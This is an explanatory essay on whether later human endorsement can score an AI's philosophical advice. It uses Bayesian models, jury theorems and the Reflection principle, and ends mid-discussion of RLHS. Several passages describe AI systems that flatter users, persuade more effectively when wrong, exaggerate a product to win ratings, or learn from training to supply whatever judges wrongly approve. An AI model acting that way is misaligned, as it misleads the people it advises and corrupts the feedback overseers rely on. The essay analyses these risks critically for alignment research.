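# Later human endorsement as evidence that an AI's philosophical advice was right

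## What does it mean to score philosophical advice by later endorsement?

Later endorsement is a person's judgment, after a period of reflection, that a piece of advice was right. AI systems now give advice on ethics and other parts of philosophy, where nobody can look up the answer, and one proposal is to score that advice by whether people still endorse it later. The proposal draws on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, and on a much older philosophical dispute over whether a person's considered approval is a sign that something is good or is what makes it good.

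In one hypothetical case, the trustees of a foundation that funds animal welfare work ask an AI how much weight to give insect suffering when they compare grants. The AI advises them to give it more weight than they do now, though far less than a hen's suffering. It argues that insects may feel pain, that farming affects enormous numbers of them, and that a small chance multiplied by an enormous number can still be large. The trustees move a tenth of their budget. A year later, someone asks them whether the advice was right.

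### Why no outcome settles the question

The foundation can estimate how many insects its grants spared from a slow-acting pesticide that year, and a biologist may learn whether a certain beetle guards a wounded leg, which would bear on whether beetles feel pain. But no count or experiment can answer the questions the trustees needed help with: how much an insect's pain matters compared with a hen's, and whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of suffering deserves a hundredth of the concern.

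Many questions outside philosophy are also hard to check. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares philosophy with forecasting and with arguments that a new AI system is safe to release. People in 2025 couldn't easily grade a forecast about 2027, but they could grade older forecasts or shorter-term ones and learn from those which methods work. Carlsmith argues that ethics never provides this kind of empirical feedback, so it has no stock of settled cases to practise on.

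A commenter on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, an essay on how philosophical reasoning works, argued that people who reason without regular feedback from reality end up confused, and that building a company would clarify more than thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up that way. The commenter pointed to better practical decisions and a clearer sense of personal values. Such experience would probably make the trustees better at running a foundation, but it is hard to see how it would help them decide how much weight to give insects.

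Without outcomes, developers rely on human opinion, and the easiest opinion to collect is what the user thinks at the time. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a good reason to distrust it. They tested four versions of one language model, each with different standing instructions, on factual questions while a user pressed for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy above agreement scored 81.9%, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss contested policies or get advice on their emails, and they rated the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so the experiment does not show that people gave any particular true answer a lower rating, but it suggests that a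 manner that protects accuracy reduces immediate approval. People who discussed policy with the accurate version were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the version with no special instructions, and good philosophical advice perhaps should have that effect.

*AI for AI for epistemics*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the same problem in conceptual work. People are bad at telling, in the moment, whether a clarification has clarified anything or merely satisfied them, so training an AI on what they find helpful could reward persuasiveness. If the problem is judging on the spot, an obvious remedy is to ask later. The proposal assumes that the trustees will be better judges after a year, when they have met objections and tried the principle on cases they had not thought of, and the pleasure of a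 neat argument has worn off.

Developers could instead drop human approval and reward some internal mark of good reasoning. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested this by training a small language model on moral dilemmas from literature, rewarding arguments that won a tournament the model itself judged. The model became more decisive, and its verdicts depended less on the order of presentation, but its moral judgment did not improve. It more often accepted people's framing of their own personal conflicts, and it became worse at interpreting fables.

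In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes another approach, which Carl Shulman suggested. Developers would train several AIs on different methods of reasoning, find which method does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that method on the rest. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that success in ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions, which an AI could lack even if it did well in physics or forecasting. Later endorsement at least tests the advice itself, by asking people about it.

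### From advice to score

Suppose the foundation adopts the proposal. When the AI gives its advice, someone records exactly what it recommended and why, because a year later the trustees may well remember a simpler version than the one they received. The time between the advice and the verdict used to score it is the lag. During the lag, the trustees follow the advice or decline to, and they reflect on it, perhaps by reading two critics, hearing from a biologist and spending an afternoon in argument. They then answer a set question about the advice, and the foundation turns their answers into a score and puts it to use.

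The wording of the question can change whether people endorse the advice. Carlsmith notes that an AI might foresee that people will give different answers depending on how it presents a question. He is discussing AIs that ask humans what counts as manipulation, but wording could influence the trustees in the same way. The same trustees could give opposite answers to "Was it right to take insects seriously?" and "Was it right to take a tenth of the money from hens?" If the foundation fixes the wording before the lag begins, nobody can choose a more favorable version afterwards.

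The foundation must also decide how to turn the trustees' answers into numbers. It can count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, or use a scale, but it also needs a rule for trustees who no longer have a view or have left the board. A single verdict is weak evidence about an adviser, so the useful figure would usually be the share of advice the trustees still endorse, such as thirty-one pieces out of forty.

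Someone also has to judge the advice, and the natural candidate is the advisee, the person who received it. The trustees know what they asked and have lived with the answer, but they have also spent a year defending a decision they based on it. A decoupled judge, an outsider whose own views the advice did not affect, would avoid that problem but would know less about the foundation. A panel would reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks but would need a rule for split votes.

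Any of these judges has to be able to recognise good philosophy, and writers disagree about how common that ability is. Bentham's Bulldog holds that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, readers can see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the late twentieth century, is very good at philosophy even if they can't match him. Dai thinks that humans often cannot recognise good philosophy, and cites the popularity among professional philosophers of "two-boxing", one of the two standard answers to a puzzle about rational choice called Newcomb's problem. Both rely on examples, and Dai's will persuade only readers who already think two-boxing is a mistake. It is hard to test which of them is right without an independent way to check philosophical answers.

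The judges also need to know whether they are endorsing the conclusion that insects deserve more weight, the argument for it, or the decision to follow the advice. Someone can easily endorse one of these without the others. A trustee may accept the conclusion but think the argument poor. Another may be glad the foundation moved the money because the new programme attracted excellent staff, which is no evidence that insects deserve more weight.

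Advice can also be reasonable when the AI gives it and still turn out to be false. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the example of an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A person can judge the choice without opening either box, by working out which was more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knew. Similarly, the trustees might judge that the AI weighed the evidence on insect pain well, even if a later discovery has overturned its conclusion. That advice would count as a success if scored on its reasoning, but as a failure if scored on whether its conclusion was true. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AIs, which would then grade their successors, and that the graders mark the quality of the reasoning whether or not they agree with the answer.

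How much any of this matters depends on what the foundation or the developer wants the score for. Trustees who use a verdict to revisit a grant need only their own honest opinion, and they can change course the next day. An auditor compiling the AI's record needs verdicts that are comparable across advisees. Training is the most demanding use, because it changes the AI to raise the score, so the AI learns to supply whatever the judges wrongly approve of. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, raises a general version of this worry. In philosophy and conceptual work, nobody can get a highly accurate answer to train against simply by spending much more effort, so an AI trained on human judgment may end up approximating that judgment, errors included. The group thinks researchers could get some signal on whether this has happened by training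 an AI under deliberately weak oversight, examining it under stronger oversight, and measuring how far its performance drops. That test needs a better judge than the one used in training, and it is not obvious who that would be for a question like how much weight to give insect suffering.

### A target and a measurement

The idea of guiding an AI by considered approval goes back at least to 2014, when Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In his follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider that action good "upon reflection".

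Approval-directed agents were attractive partly because designers would not have to solve philosophy first. A designer who gives an AI a fixed goal may also commit it to a theory of rational choice and a way of handling tiny probabilities, and a mistake in either could persist. An approval-directed agent may also hold a bad theory, but if the theory has plainly repugnant consequences, the operator would not approve of acting on them, so those actions rank low under V.

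Carlsmith's essay applies a similar standard to philosophy. AIs will have to extend human concepts such as honesty and manipulation to situations that humans have never met, and he regards philosophy as the way people decide how to extend concepts. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of this, but he is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it rather than reason in some other way.

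Both accounts define a target by what people *would* approve of if they reflected, whether or not anyone ever does. Scoring advice by the verdicts people actually give later is a further step that neither definition includes. Carlsmith's suggestions for making progress range from collecting good examples of philosophical reasoning to inspecting how an AI reaches its conclusions, but they don't include waiting for later verdicts.

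*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) comes closer to using a person's judgment at a specific time. It uses τ for the whole course of events up to some final time, including what the AI did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed, and θ for the person's preferences at that final time. D(τ; θ) measures dissatisfaction in retrospect. It is high when the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low when the person stably endorses it. An AI's way of acting is admissible only if D stays within a set tolerance. This limits what the AI may do in pursuit of the person's well-being, so it does not reward the AI for maximizing endorsement. Because D covers the whole course of events, it is closer to measuring whether the trustees are content with the year than whether the advice about insects was correct. The AI in the model also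 has to infer the person's preferences from behaviour, feedback and language, whereas the trustees would be asked directly.

Christiano does consider how real verdicts would be collected. An AI can learn from examples of reflective judgment only if people actually reflect, so the reflection has to be short. He imagines humans interacting with existing AI systems for about a week, and calls it a big open question whether that would leave them well enough informed. The timing also differs, since Christiano's operator rates an action from a description of it, whereas the trustees look back on something they have already done.

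People easily underestimate how much the measurement differs from the definition. The definition requires the trustees to reflect under idealised conditions, with more information, time, clarity or freedom from pressure than people ordinarily have. The endorsement actually measured comes from a board meeting that has to finish by five, where one trustee has read the critics and two have skimmed a summary.

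### Evidence of the truth, or what the truth consists in

Even a verdict given under excellent conditions supports different conclusions depending on what makes philosophical advice correct. On one view, the right weight for insect suffering is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Endorsement is then only evidence of that fact, and the trustees could reflect carefully, agree unanimously and still be wrong. On the other view, there is no such independent fact, and endorsement by the trustees, or by people generally, under the right conditions is what makes the advice correct. Versions of this view include ideal-adviser theories, which define what is good for a person by what a better-informed version of that person would recommend.

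On the second view, the trustees can still be wrong. Their verdict after a rushed meeting may differ from the one they would have reached under the right conditions, and then it is mistaken by their own standard. But the scorer only has to establish whether the actual verdict matches the idealised one. If correctness is independent of what the trustees would endorse, the scorer must also establish whether the idealised verdict is true.

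The views also treat disagreement differently. A second foundation might receive the same advice, reflect on it just as well and reject it. If there is an independent truth about the weight of insect suffering, at least one board has made an error, and the AI's record is less reliable than it looks. If correctness consists in endorsement by the people concerned, the advice may have been right for one board and wrong for the other, and averaging the two verdicts would hide that. Carlsmith accepts that different humans might endorse different philosophy even after reflection, and he likens the question of whose philosophy an AI should do to that of whose wishes it should serve.

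Both views can apply to a single piece of advice. Whether beetles feel anything seems not to depend on anyone's attitudes, but how much their feelings should count might. Bentham's Bulldog uses a similar contrast to argue against the idea that philosophy in general is about human attitudes, since whether God exists is not a fact about what people value. In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truths did consist in what people would care about under certain conditions, they would be easier for AIs to learn, because what people would care about is verifiable. This seems to understate the difficulty of verification, which requires someone to specify the conditions and then either produce them or predict what people would care about under them. Christiano needed only to define reflection, and he called even that a tricky philosophical problem.

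Carlsmith declines to choose between the views, which is why he writes "human-like" rather than "correct". His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case. People may still care a great deal that the extension follows their own way of reasoning, because it is theirs, even though they may be unable to describe it. It is probably complicated and shaped by accidents of human psychology. He suspects that the same applies outside ethics, for instance when people decide whether an old concept still applies after science has changed the picture of the world it came from. Still, he allows that there may be an objectively right way to do philosophy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave,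 is similarly cautious and does not use "good values" to mean a fixed set of correct values.

This reserve makes Carlsmith wary of treating agreement as an answer key. He says that people can observe how ethical thinking changes and where it settles, but that whether the settled view is right is a different question. To him, points of consensus feel much less like "ground truth" than the result of a forecast does. Suppose that within ten years every foundation that received the insect advice had come to endorse it. If there is an independent truth about insects, the endorsement rate would be 100% whether the foundations had found that truth or followed a change in moral fashion. If correctness consists in endorsement under the right conditions, the agreement shows that the advice was right only if those conditions held, and checking that would require looking at how each board reached its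 verdict.

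## How much does a later endorsement prove?

An endorsement is evidence that advice was right only if people endorse right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose that, after a year of reflection, people like the trustees endorse 80% of the right advice they received and 30% of the wrong advice. These figures are invented, and to measure the real ones directly on a question like how much insect suffering matters, someone would already have to know which advice was right. The figures make sense whether correctness is an independent fact or consists in what people would endorse under ideal conditions.

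An endorsement is 2.67 times as probable if the advice was right (80%) as if it was wrong (30%). This number is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the odds after the endorsement equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Someone who thought the insect advice was as likely to be right as wrong should therefore move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2.67 to 1, which is 73% confidence that it was right. A sceptic who gave the advice a 20% chance of being right should move to 40%, and so should still think it more likely wrong than right.

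In this example people reject 70% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice, so a rejection is 3.5 times as likely if the advice is wrong. It lowers a 50% probability that the advice is right to 22%. These judges are fairly lenient, which makes their rejections stronger evidence than their endorsements. If stricter judges endorsed 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, their endorsements would be the stronger evidence.

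### Adding the AI's influence

So far the AI has had no effect on the verdict. In practice it may have framed the question in the first place, answered the trustees' doubts during the year and summarised the critics for them. Let *m* be the share of people the AI wins over among those who would otherwise have rejected the advice, and assume for now that *m* is the same for right and wrong advice. If people left to themselves endorse right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*, the new rates are

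*r* + *m*(1 − *r*) for right advice, and *w* + *m*(1 − *w*) for wrong advice.

With *m* at 0.5, the AI persuades half of the 20% who would have rejected right advice, which raises endorsement to 90%. It also persuades half of the 70% who would have rejected wrong advice, which raises endorsement to 65%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.38, so an endorsement now raises a 50% probability that the advice was right only to 58%. Although the AI is equally persuasive in both cases, it increases endorsement of wrong advice more because more people would otherwise have rejected it.

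The ratio of the rejection rates, however, is the same for every *m* below 1. People now reject wrong advice at rate (1 − *m*)(1 − *w*) and right advice at rate (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*). Dividing the first rate by the second cancels (1 − *m*) and leaves 70% over 20%, or 3.5. A trustee's rejection is therefore exactly as strong evidence against the advice when the AI is very persuasive as when it leaves the trustee alone, though a persuasive AI makes rejections rarer.

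| Share won over (*m*) | Right advice endorsed | Wrong advice endorsed | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Even odds become | Share of advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 47.5% | 1.79 | 64% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 65% | 1.38 | 58% | 22.5% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 82.5% | 1.15 | 54% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 93% | 1.05 | 51% | 4.5% |

(The last column assumes that half of all the advice is right.)

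An auditor who doesn't know how persuasive the AI is can therefore still interpret a rejection, but can hardly interpret an endorsement. Suppose advisees still endorse 31 of an AI's 40 pieces of advice, or 77.5%. We would expect that rate if the AI has no influence and 95% of its advice is right, but also if *m* is 0.5 and only 50% is right. So a developer who trains an AI to raise its endorsement rate from 55% to 77.5% can't tell from the rate whether the training turned a poor philosopher into an excellent one or only made the AI more persuasive.

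The ratio for rejections stays fixed only if the AI's manner never puts anyone off. Suppose the AI wins nobody over, and its manner irritates a fifth of the people who would have endorsed its advice into rejecting it. They then reject 36% of right advice and 76% of wrong advice, and the ratio drops from 3.5 to 2.1.

It also depends on *m* being equal for right and wrong advice, which is probably not true. An AI that persuades by giving good reasons should win over more people when it is right. If it wins over 75% of the people who would otherwise reject right advice and 25% of those who would otherwise reject wrong advice, a rejection becomes very strong evidence against the advice, with a ratio of 10.5. An endorsement has a ratio of 2.0, which is better than the 1.38 of the even-handed case but worse than the 2.67 that people managed by themselves. Endorsements would be more informative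 with the AI's influence than without it only if the AI won people over to right advice at more than nine times the rate it did to wrong advice. Even an AI that won over every rejecter of right advice and no rejecter of wrong advice would raise the ratio only to 3.33, because people would still endorse 30% of wrong advice unaided.

If an AI is more persuasive when it is wrong, a later endorsement can be no evidence for its advice, or even evidence against it. If the two figures are swapped, so that the AI wins over 25% of the rejecters when it is right and 75% when it is wrong, an endorsement has a ratio of 1.03, which makes it almost no evidence. If the 75% rises to 90%, people endorse wrong advice more often than right advice, so an endorsement counts slightly against the advice. An AI might be more persuasive when wrong if it argues plainly when the reasons are good and uses flattery or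 selective quotation when they are not. Experiments on AI persuasion can measure how far people's views move, but experimenters can't separate the effects of right and wrong advice unless they know which is which.

### Measuring influence by arguing both sides

We can learn a lot about an AI's influence without knowing the right answer by having it argue both sides. Let P be the claim that insect suffering deserves more weight than foundations now give it. An experimenter recruits 400 people who work for foundations and randomly assigns each to hear the AI's best case for P or its best case for not-P. Everyone then gets the same time to reflect and the same critics to read before choosing between P and not-P. Suppose 70% of those who heard the case for P endorse P, and 65% of those who heard the case for not-P endorse not-P.

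At least 35% of these people would then endorse whichever side they were given. In the group that heard the case for P, 30% resisted it, and in the group that heard the case for not-P, 35% did. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each percentage is also an estimate for all 400. If nobody would resist both cases, 65% would resist one of them and the remaining 35% would resist neither. If some people would resist both, the share who would endorse either side is larger. In general, with endorsement rates *a* and *b*, this share is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, which is 65% here.

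A contrary person would endorse P after hearing the case against it and not-P after hearing the case for it. If nobody in the sample is contrary, the minimum is the exact figure, and the 400 divide into 35% who would endorse P either way, 30% who would endorse not-P either way, and 35% who follow the AI. Each contrary person in the sample implies one more follower above the minimum.

The bound holds only if assignment is random and the groups are large enough. With 200 people in each group, sampling error alone gives the 35% figure a range of about 26% to 44%. People in different groups must not discuss what they heard with each other. Nearly everyone has to come back for the final question, since people who felt pushed may be the most likely to drop out. The question also has to be a forced choice between P and not-P. If the experimenter asks one group "Do you agree that P?" and the other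 "Do you agree that not-P?", people who say yes to most things will look like followers of the AI.

A follower hasn't necessarily made a mistake in reasoning. When the considerations on each side are nearly balanced, it is reasonable for people to lean towards the side whose best case they have heard, and a follower could do this both times. But P and not-P can't both be right, so at least 35% of the people in this experiment would have endorsed a wrong answer if the AI had argued for it.

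The two rates also limit how much an endorsement of this advice could prove. If P is true, people endorse the right side 70% of the time and the wrong side 65% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1.08. If P is false, the ratio is 0.93. Either way, an endorsement is almost no evidence that the advice was right, and the experimenter can establish this without taking a view about insects. The same method works for a whole set of questions. The likelihood ratio is highest if the side with more endorsers was right every time, so its ceiling is the average of the higher rates divided by the average of the lower ones. The true figure may be well below that.

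A third group, which reflects for the same length of time without hearing from the AI, would give an estimate of *m* itself. If 55% of this group endorse P, the case for P persuaded a third of the people who would otherwise have rejected P (15 points out of 45), and the case for not-P persuaded 36% of those who would otherwise have endorsed it (20 points out of 55). Both figures assume that the AI drove nobody away from the side it argued for. The main weakness of the design is that it measures the effect of an AI told to argue for a side. The trustees' AI was giving advice, and it might have presented the other side more fairly, or been more persuasive because it seemed to have no side.

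### Why a hundred endorsers are not a hundred witnesses

The ratios from several endorsements should not be multiplied together as if the endorsements were independent. Multiplying ten endorsements with a ratio of 2.67 each would turn even odds into about 18,000 to 1. Even with *m* at 0.5, a hundred unanimous endorsements with a ratio of 1.38 each would produce odds of more than a hundred trillion to one. Nobody should be that confident about the weight of insect suffering because a hundred users of the same AI agree about it.

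The case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose that each member of a group has the same chance, above one half, of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and that each is right or wrong independently of the others. Then the chance that the majority is correct rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

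The AI's influence can make people fail the competence condition. Without it, they reject 70% of wrong advice, so they judge both right and wrong advice correctly more often than not. If the AI wins over half of those who would have rejected wrong advice (*m* = 0.5), only 35% of people reject it. The theorem then works in reverse, making larger groups more likely to be wrong. In a group of 101 such people, a majority would endorse the wrong advice more than 99% of the time. With the rates used here, this reversal begins once *m* exceeds about 29%.

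The independence condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. If the hundred endorsers have never met and give their verdicts in secret, that only ensures that they don't cause each other's verdicts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Their verdicts can still be right or wrong together because of a common cause, such as shared evidence or a shared way of framing the problem. When one AI gives a hundred foundations the same argument about small chances and enormous numbers, it gives them both the same evidence and the same framing.

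This dependence arises because people who use the same AI hear the same arguments, and some arguments persuade almost everyone while others persuade almost nobody. If the AI were equally likely to persuade anyone of any piece of advice, and persuaded each person independently, its influence would make every endorsement weaker evidence without linking the endorsements to one another.

Statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size. If *n* verdicts are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of a single verdict divided by *n*. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. So the *n* verdicts are only as precise as

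*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100 divided by 20.8, or about 5. Recruiting 900 more people barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion for estimates with correlated errors, and described the upper limits on their precision as remarkably low.

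A correlation of 0.2 does not require much copying. In a classic model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. If the leader and the voters are equally reliable, the correlation between any two voters is the square of that probability. If people adopt the AI's judgment 45% of the time and otherwise judge independently, the correlation between their judgments is therefore 0.2.

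With *m* at 0.5, about 90 of a hundred people should endorse right advice and about 65 should endorse wrong advice. If the hundred people judged independently, an auditor who knew these rates could easily tell the two cases apart by looking at the share who endorsed the advice, rather than at whether a majority did. With an effective sample of five, the share endorsing wrong advice would typically differ from 65% by about 22 points, nearly as much as the 25-point gap between the two rates.

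Even the effective sample size can overstate the evidence when everyone agrees. Suppose wrong advice has a 10% chance of coming with an argument that persuades everyone who hears it. Then wrong advice has at least a 10% chance of unanimous endorsement, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the advice being right can't exceed 10, however many people endorse it. A 50% prior probability that the advice is right would rise to at most 91%. Adding endorsers makes it less likely that they all erred independently, but it doesn't help rule out an argument that persuades everyone.

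*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found this pattern among AI judges. Nine language models from seven developers, released in 2024 and 2025, classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Condorcet's reasoning predicts. A foundation that replaced its trustees with a panel of AI judges would probably have the same problem, although classifying sentences is very different from answering ethical questions.

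Consulting several AIs instead of one may not restore independence either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already settled, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, and even in that range a hundred people are only as informative as three to nine independent ones. The 0.77 somewhat overstates how much bias the models share, because two forecasters who both sensibly give a coin toss 50% will make identical errors whichever way it lands. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on a prediction website and found none, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Those forecasters were also unusually skilled and predicted much better than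 the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

Shared influence can make a group more reliable if the source is better than the people who follow it. In *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, Richardson, Davis and Keil cite several studies in which people who influenced each other reached a more accurate consensus. But they also describe experiments suggesting that observers are poor at noticing when agreement adds little evidence. Participants watched several people each draw a ball from an urn and guess which colour was more common inside. They trusted a unanimous verdict just as much when each person had heard the earlier guesses as when nobody had. Other participants did become suspicious when all the guessers had looked at the same ball. A hundred people who have heard the same argument from an AI resemble the guessers who looked at the same ball, so anyone interpreting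 their endorsement rate would need to know that they had all heard that argument.

### Deferring to one's future opinion

The trustees might look at the matter from the other end of the year. When the AI gives its advice they are undecided, but they can ask what they expect to think later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that they should defer to that later opinion. His Reflection principle holds that a person's present confidence in a claim A, on the supposition that their confidence at some later time will be *r*, should itself be *r*:

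*Cr*₀(A | *Cr*₁(A) = *r*) = *r*

Here *Cr*₀ is the person's present confidence and *Cr*₁ their later confidence. Present confidence should therefore equal the average of the possible later confidences, each weighted by how likely it is. A trustee who is certain that in a year they will be 90% confident that insects deserve more weight should be 90% confident of it today.

Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. A trustee who is 50% confident of P, and certain to be 90% confident in a year, will accept 50 cents today for a ticket that pays a dollar if P is true, and will pay 90 cents to buy it back next year. The trustee loses 40 cents whether or not P is true. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) dropped the betting argument and appealed to the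 example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster announces in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, but every overnight update allowed by the forecaster's own rules will bring it below 20%, something is wrong with the evening forecast.

The principle makes later endorsement look like an ideal standard because it treats the later self as an expert. Its critics point out that people can sometimes foresee that their later self will not be one. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take LSQ knows they will soon believe they can fly, but should not believe it now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) adds the case of an agnostic student about to enroll at William James University, where the professors hold that people may choose their beliefs. The student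 expects to become a believer there, but the prospect of enrolling is not evidence that God exists.

Briggs doesn't think such people are irrational, even though a bookmaker could exploit them. On this account, the betting losses reveal self-doubt, a suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be faulty, and it isn't inconsistent to have that suspicion. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) attacks the betting argument itself. It argues that people who violate Reflection but revise their beliefs by conditionalisation need not face a sure loss, unless we make some doubtful assumptions of infallibility. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule, a person who learns E adopts the confidence in A that they previously had supposing E.

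The repair that Briggs offers has two parts. People should obey Reflection fully only if they are certain that they will learn nothing false and will conditionalise on what they learn. Otherwise they should adjust for how far they expect to fall short:

*Cr*₀(A | *Cr*₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − *D*ᵣ

*D*ᵣ is how much the person expects a later confidence of *r* to exceed what the later evidence will support. In the LSQ case, *D*ᵣ grows as the person becomes more certain of taking the drug, until the later belief provides no evidence.

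The influence term *m* plays the same role in the likelihood-ratio model. Suppose trustees start at even odds and those who endorse the advice end up 90% confident. With no influence from the AI, the endorsement justifies only 73% confidence, so *D*ᵣ is 17 points. With *m* at 0.5, it justifies 58%, and *D*ᵣ is 32 points.

In another of Briggs's cases, taken from Patrick Maher, the influence is complete. Your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and otherwise he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If you learn now that you will later be certain of heads, you should be 95% confident of heads: 90% for the chance that he knows, plus half of the remaining 10% for a lucky guess. That confidence comes entirely from what you already thought of Persi. You can infer from your later certainty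 what he reported but not whether he was right, because he would have convinced you of tails just as easily. In a two-sided experiment he would convince everyone on both sides. An AI with *m* at 1 is in Persi's position, so an endorsement of its advice gives the trustees no reason to change how much they trust it.

Van Fraassen replied to cases like these. If a drug or a hypnotist controls what a person will say, the words won't express their opinion, so Reflection doesn't apply. If the person will still be in control, they should commit themselves now to changing their mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, and who is about to have that deficiency for five years. He says the scientist should answer, "Forewarned as I am, I shall take good care".

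This defence is hard to apply to a trustee who has spent a year with a persuasive AI. The trustee isn't drugged and can give reasons for every opinion. Taking care would require noticing which of those reasons are more persuasive than they should be, and a person who could do that reliably would not have been won over. Van Fraassen allows that people may foresee errors without violating Reflection, as long as the errors don't lead in a predictable direction away from the truth. An adviser's influence is predictable in this way because it pushes the trustee towards endorsing what the adviser said. A trustee who knows this has reason to discount in advance the confidence they expect to feel later.

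Other writers restrict the principle to later selves who know more. Spohn (2023) accepts the later self as an expert when it has gathered evidence, but not when it is tired, forgetful or brainwashed. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) treats deference to one's future self the same way as deference to an adviser. He handles forgetting by asking what the adviser would believe if given the evidence one has now. For the trustees, that would mean showing them the original record of the advice again before they give their verdict.

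Partial deference can be useful. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when a person should let an AI decide for them. Handing over every possible decision requires what the paper calls total trust, meaning that a person who learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least *t* must expect it to be at least *t* too. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In the paper's example, the AI gives rain a 60% chance whenever rain is certain and a 40% chance whenever it is impossible. Its stated probabilities are wrong every time, but someone who has to bet on whether it will rain still does better to let the AI choose than to rely on their own 50%. The trustees could rely on their later endorsement in the same limited way. With *m* at 0.5, advice they endorse is 58% likely to be right, which is enough to break a tie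 between two otherwise equal grants. But if moving the money makes sense only when the advice is at least 70% likely to be right, they should leave it where it is, even if every one of them feels 90% sure.

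## Are people's verdicts better after they have waited and reflected?

Suppose someone asks the trustees about the insect advice on the day they receive it and again a year later. The second verdict is worth waiting for only if the year widens the gap between how often people endorse right advice and how often they endorse wrong advice. This might happen because the trustees learn how things turned out, or simply because they have more time to think. The best evidence for waiting comes from an experiment in which people learned a new fact, but few facts settle philosophical questions in the same way.

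### When the wait reveals a fact

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. People usually give these ratings straight after a conversation, so when they rate advice they are partly guessing how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the AI can influence this guess. For example, a shopping assistant that exaggerates a television's merits may get an excellent rating from a customer who hasn't used it yet. That rating is a foresight evaluation, a judgment of advice and its predicted effects made before those effects occur. *RLHS* proposes moving the rating closer to a hindsight evaluation, which people make after experiencing the effects.

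In their main test, a shopping task, a customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight other features, and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the features, so the customer has to ask about them. The researchers scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1, the maximum.

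During training, a larger language model played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, and judged which of two such conversations had given better service. For one version of the chatbot it judged immediately, and for the other it judged only after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the customer getting home and finding that the television did not have 8K resolution. Simulating the consequences spares real customers the bad purchases, and developers don't have to wait. The simulation can help even if it contains mistakes, because the simulating model doesn't see what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more favorably.

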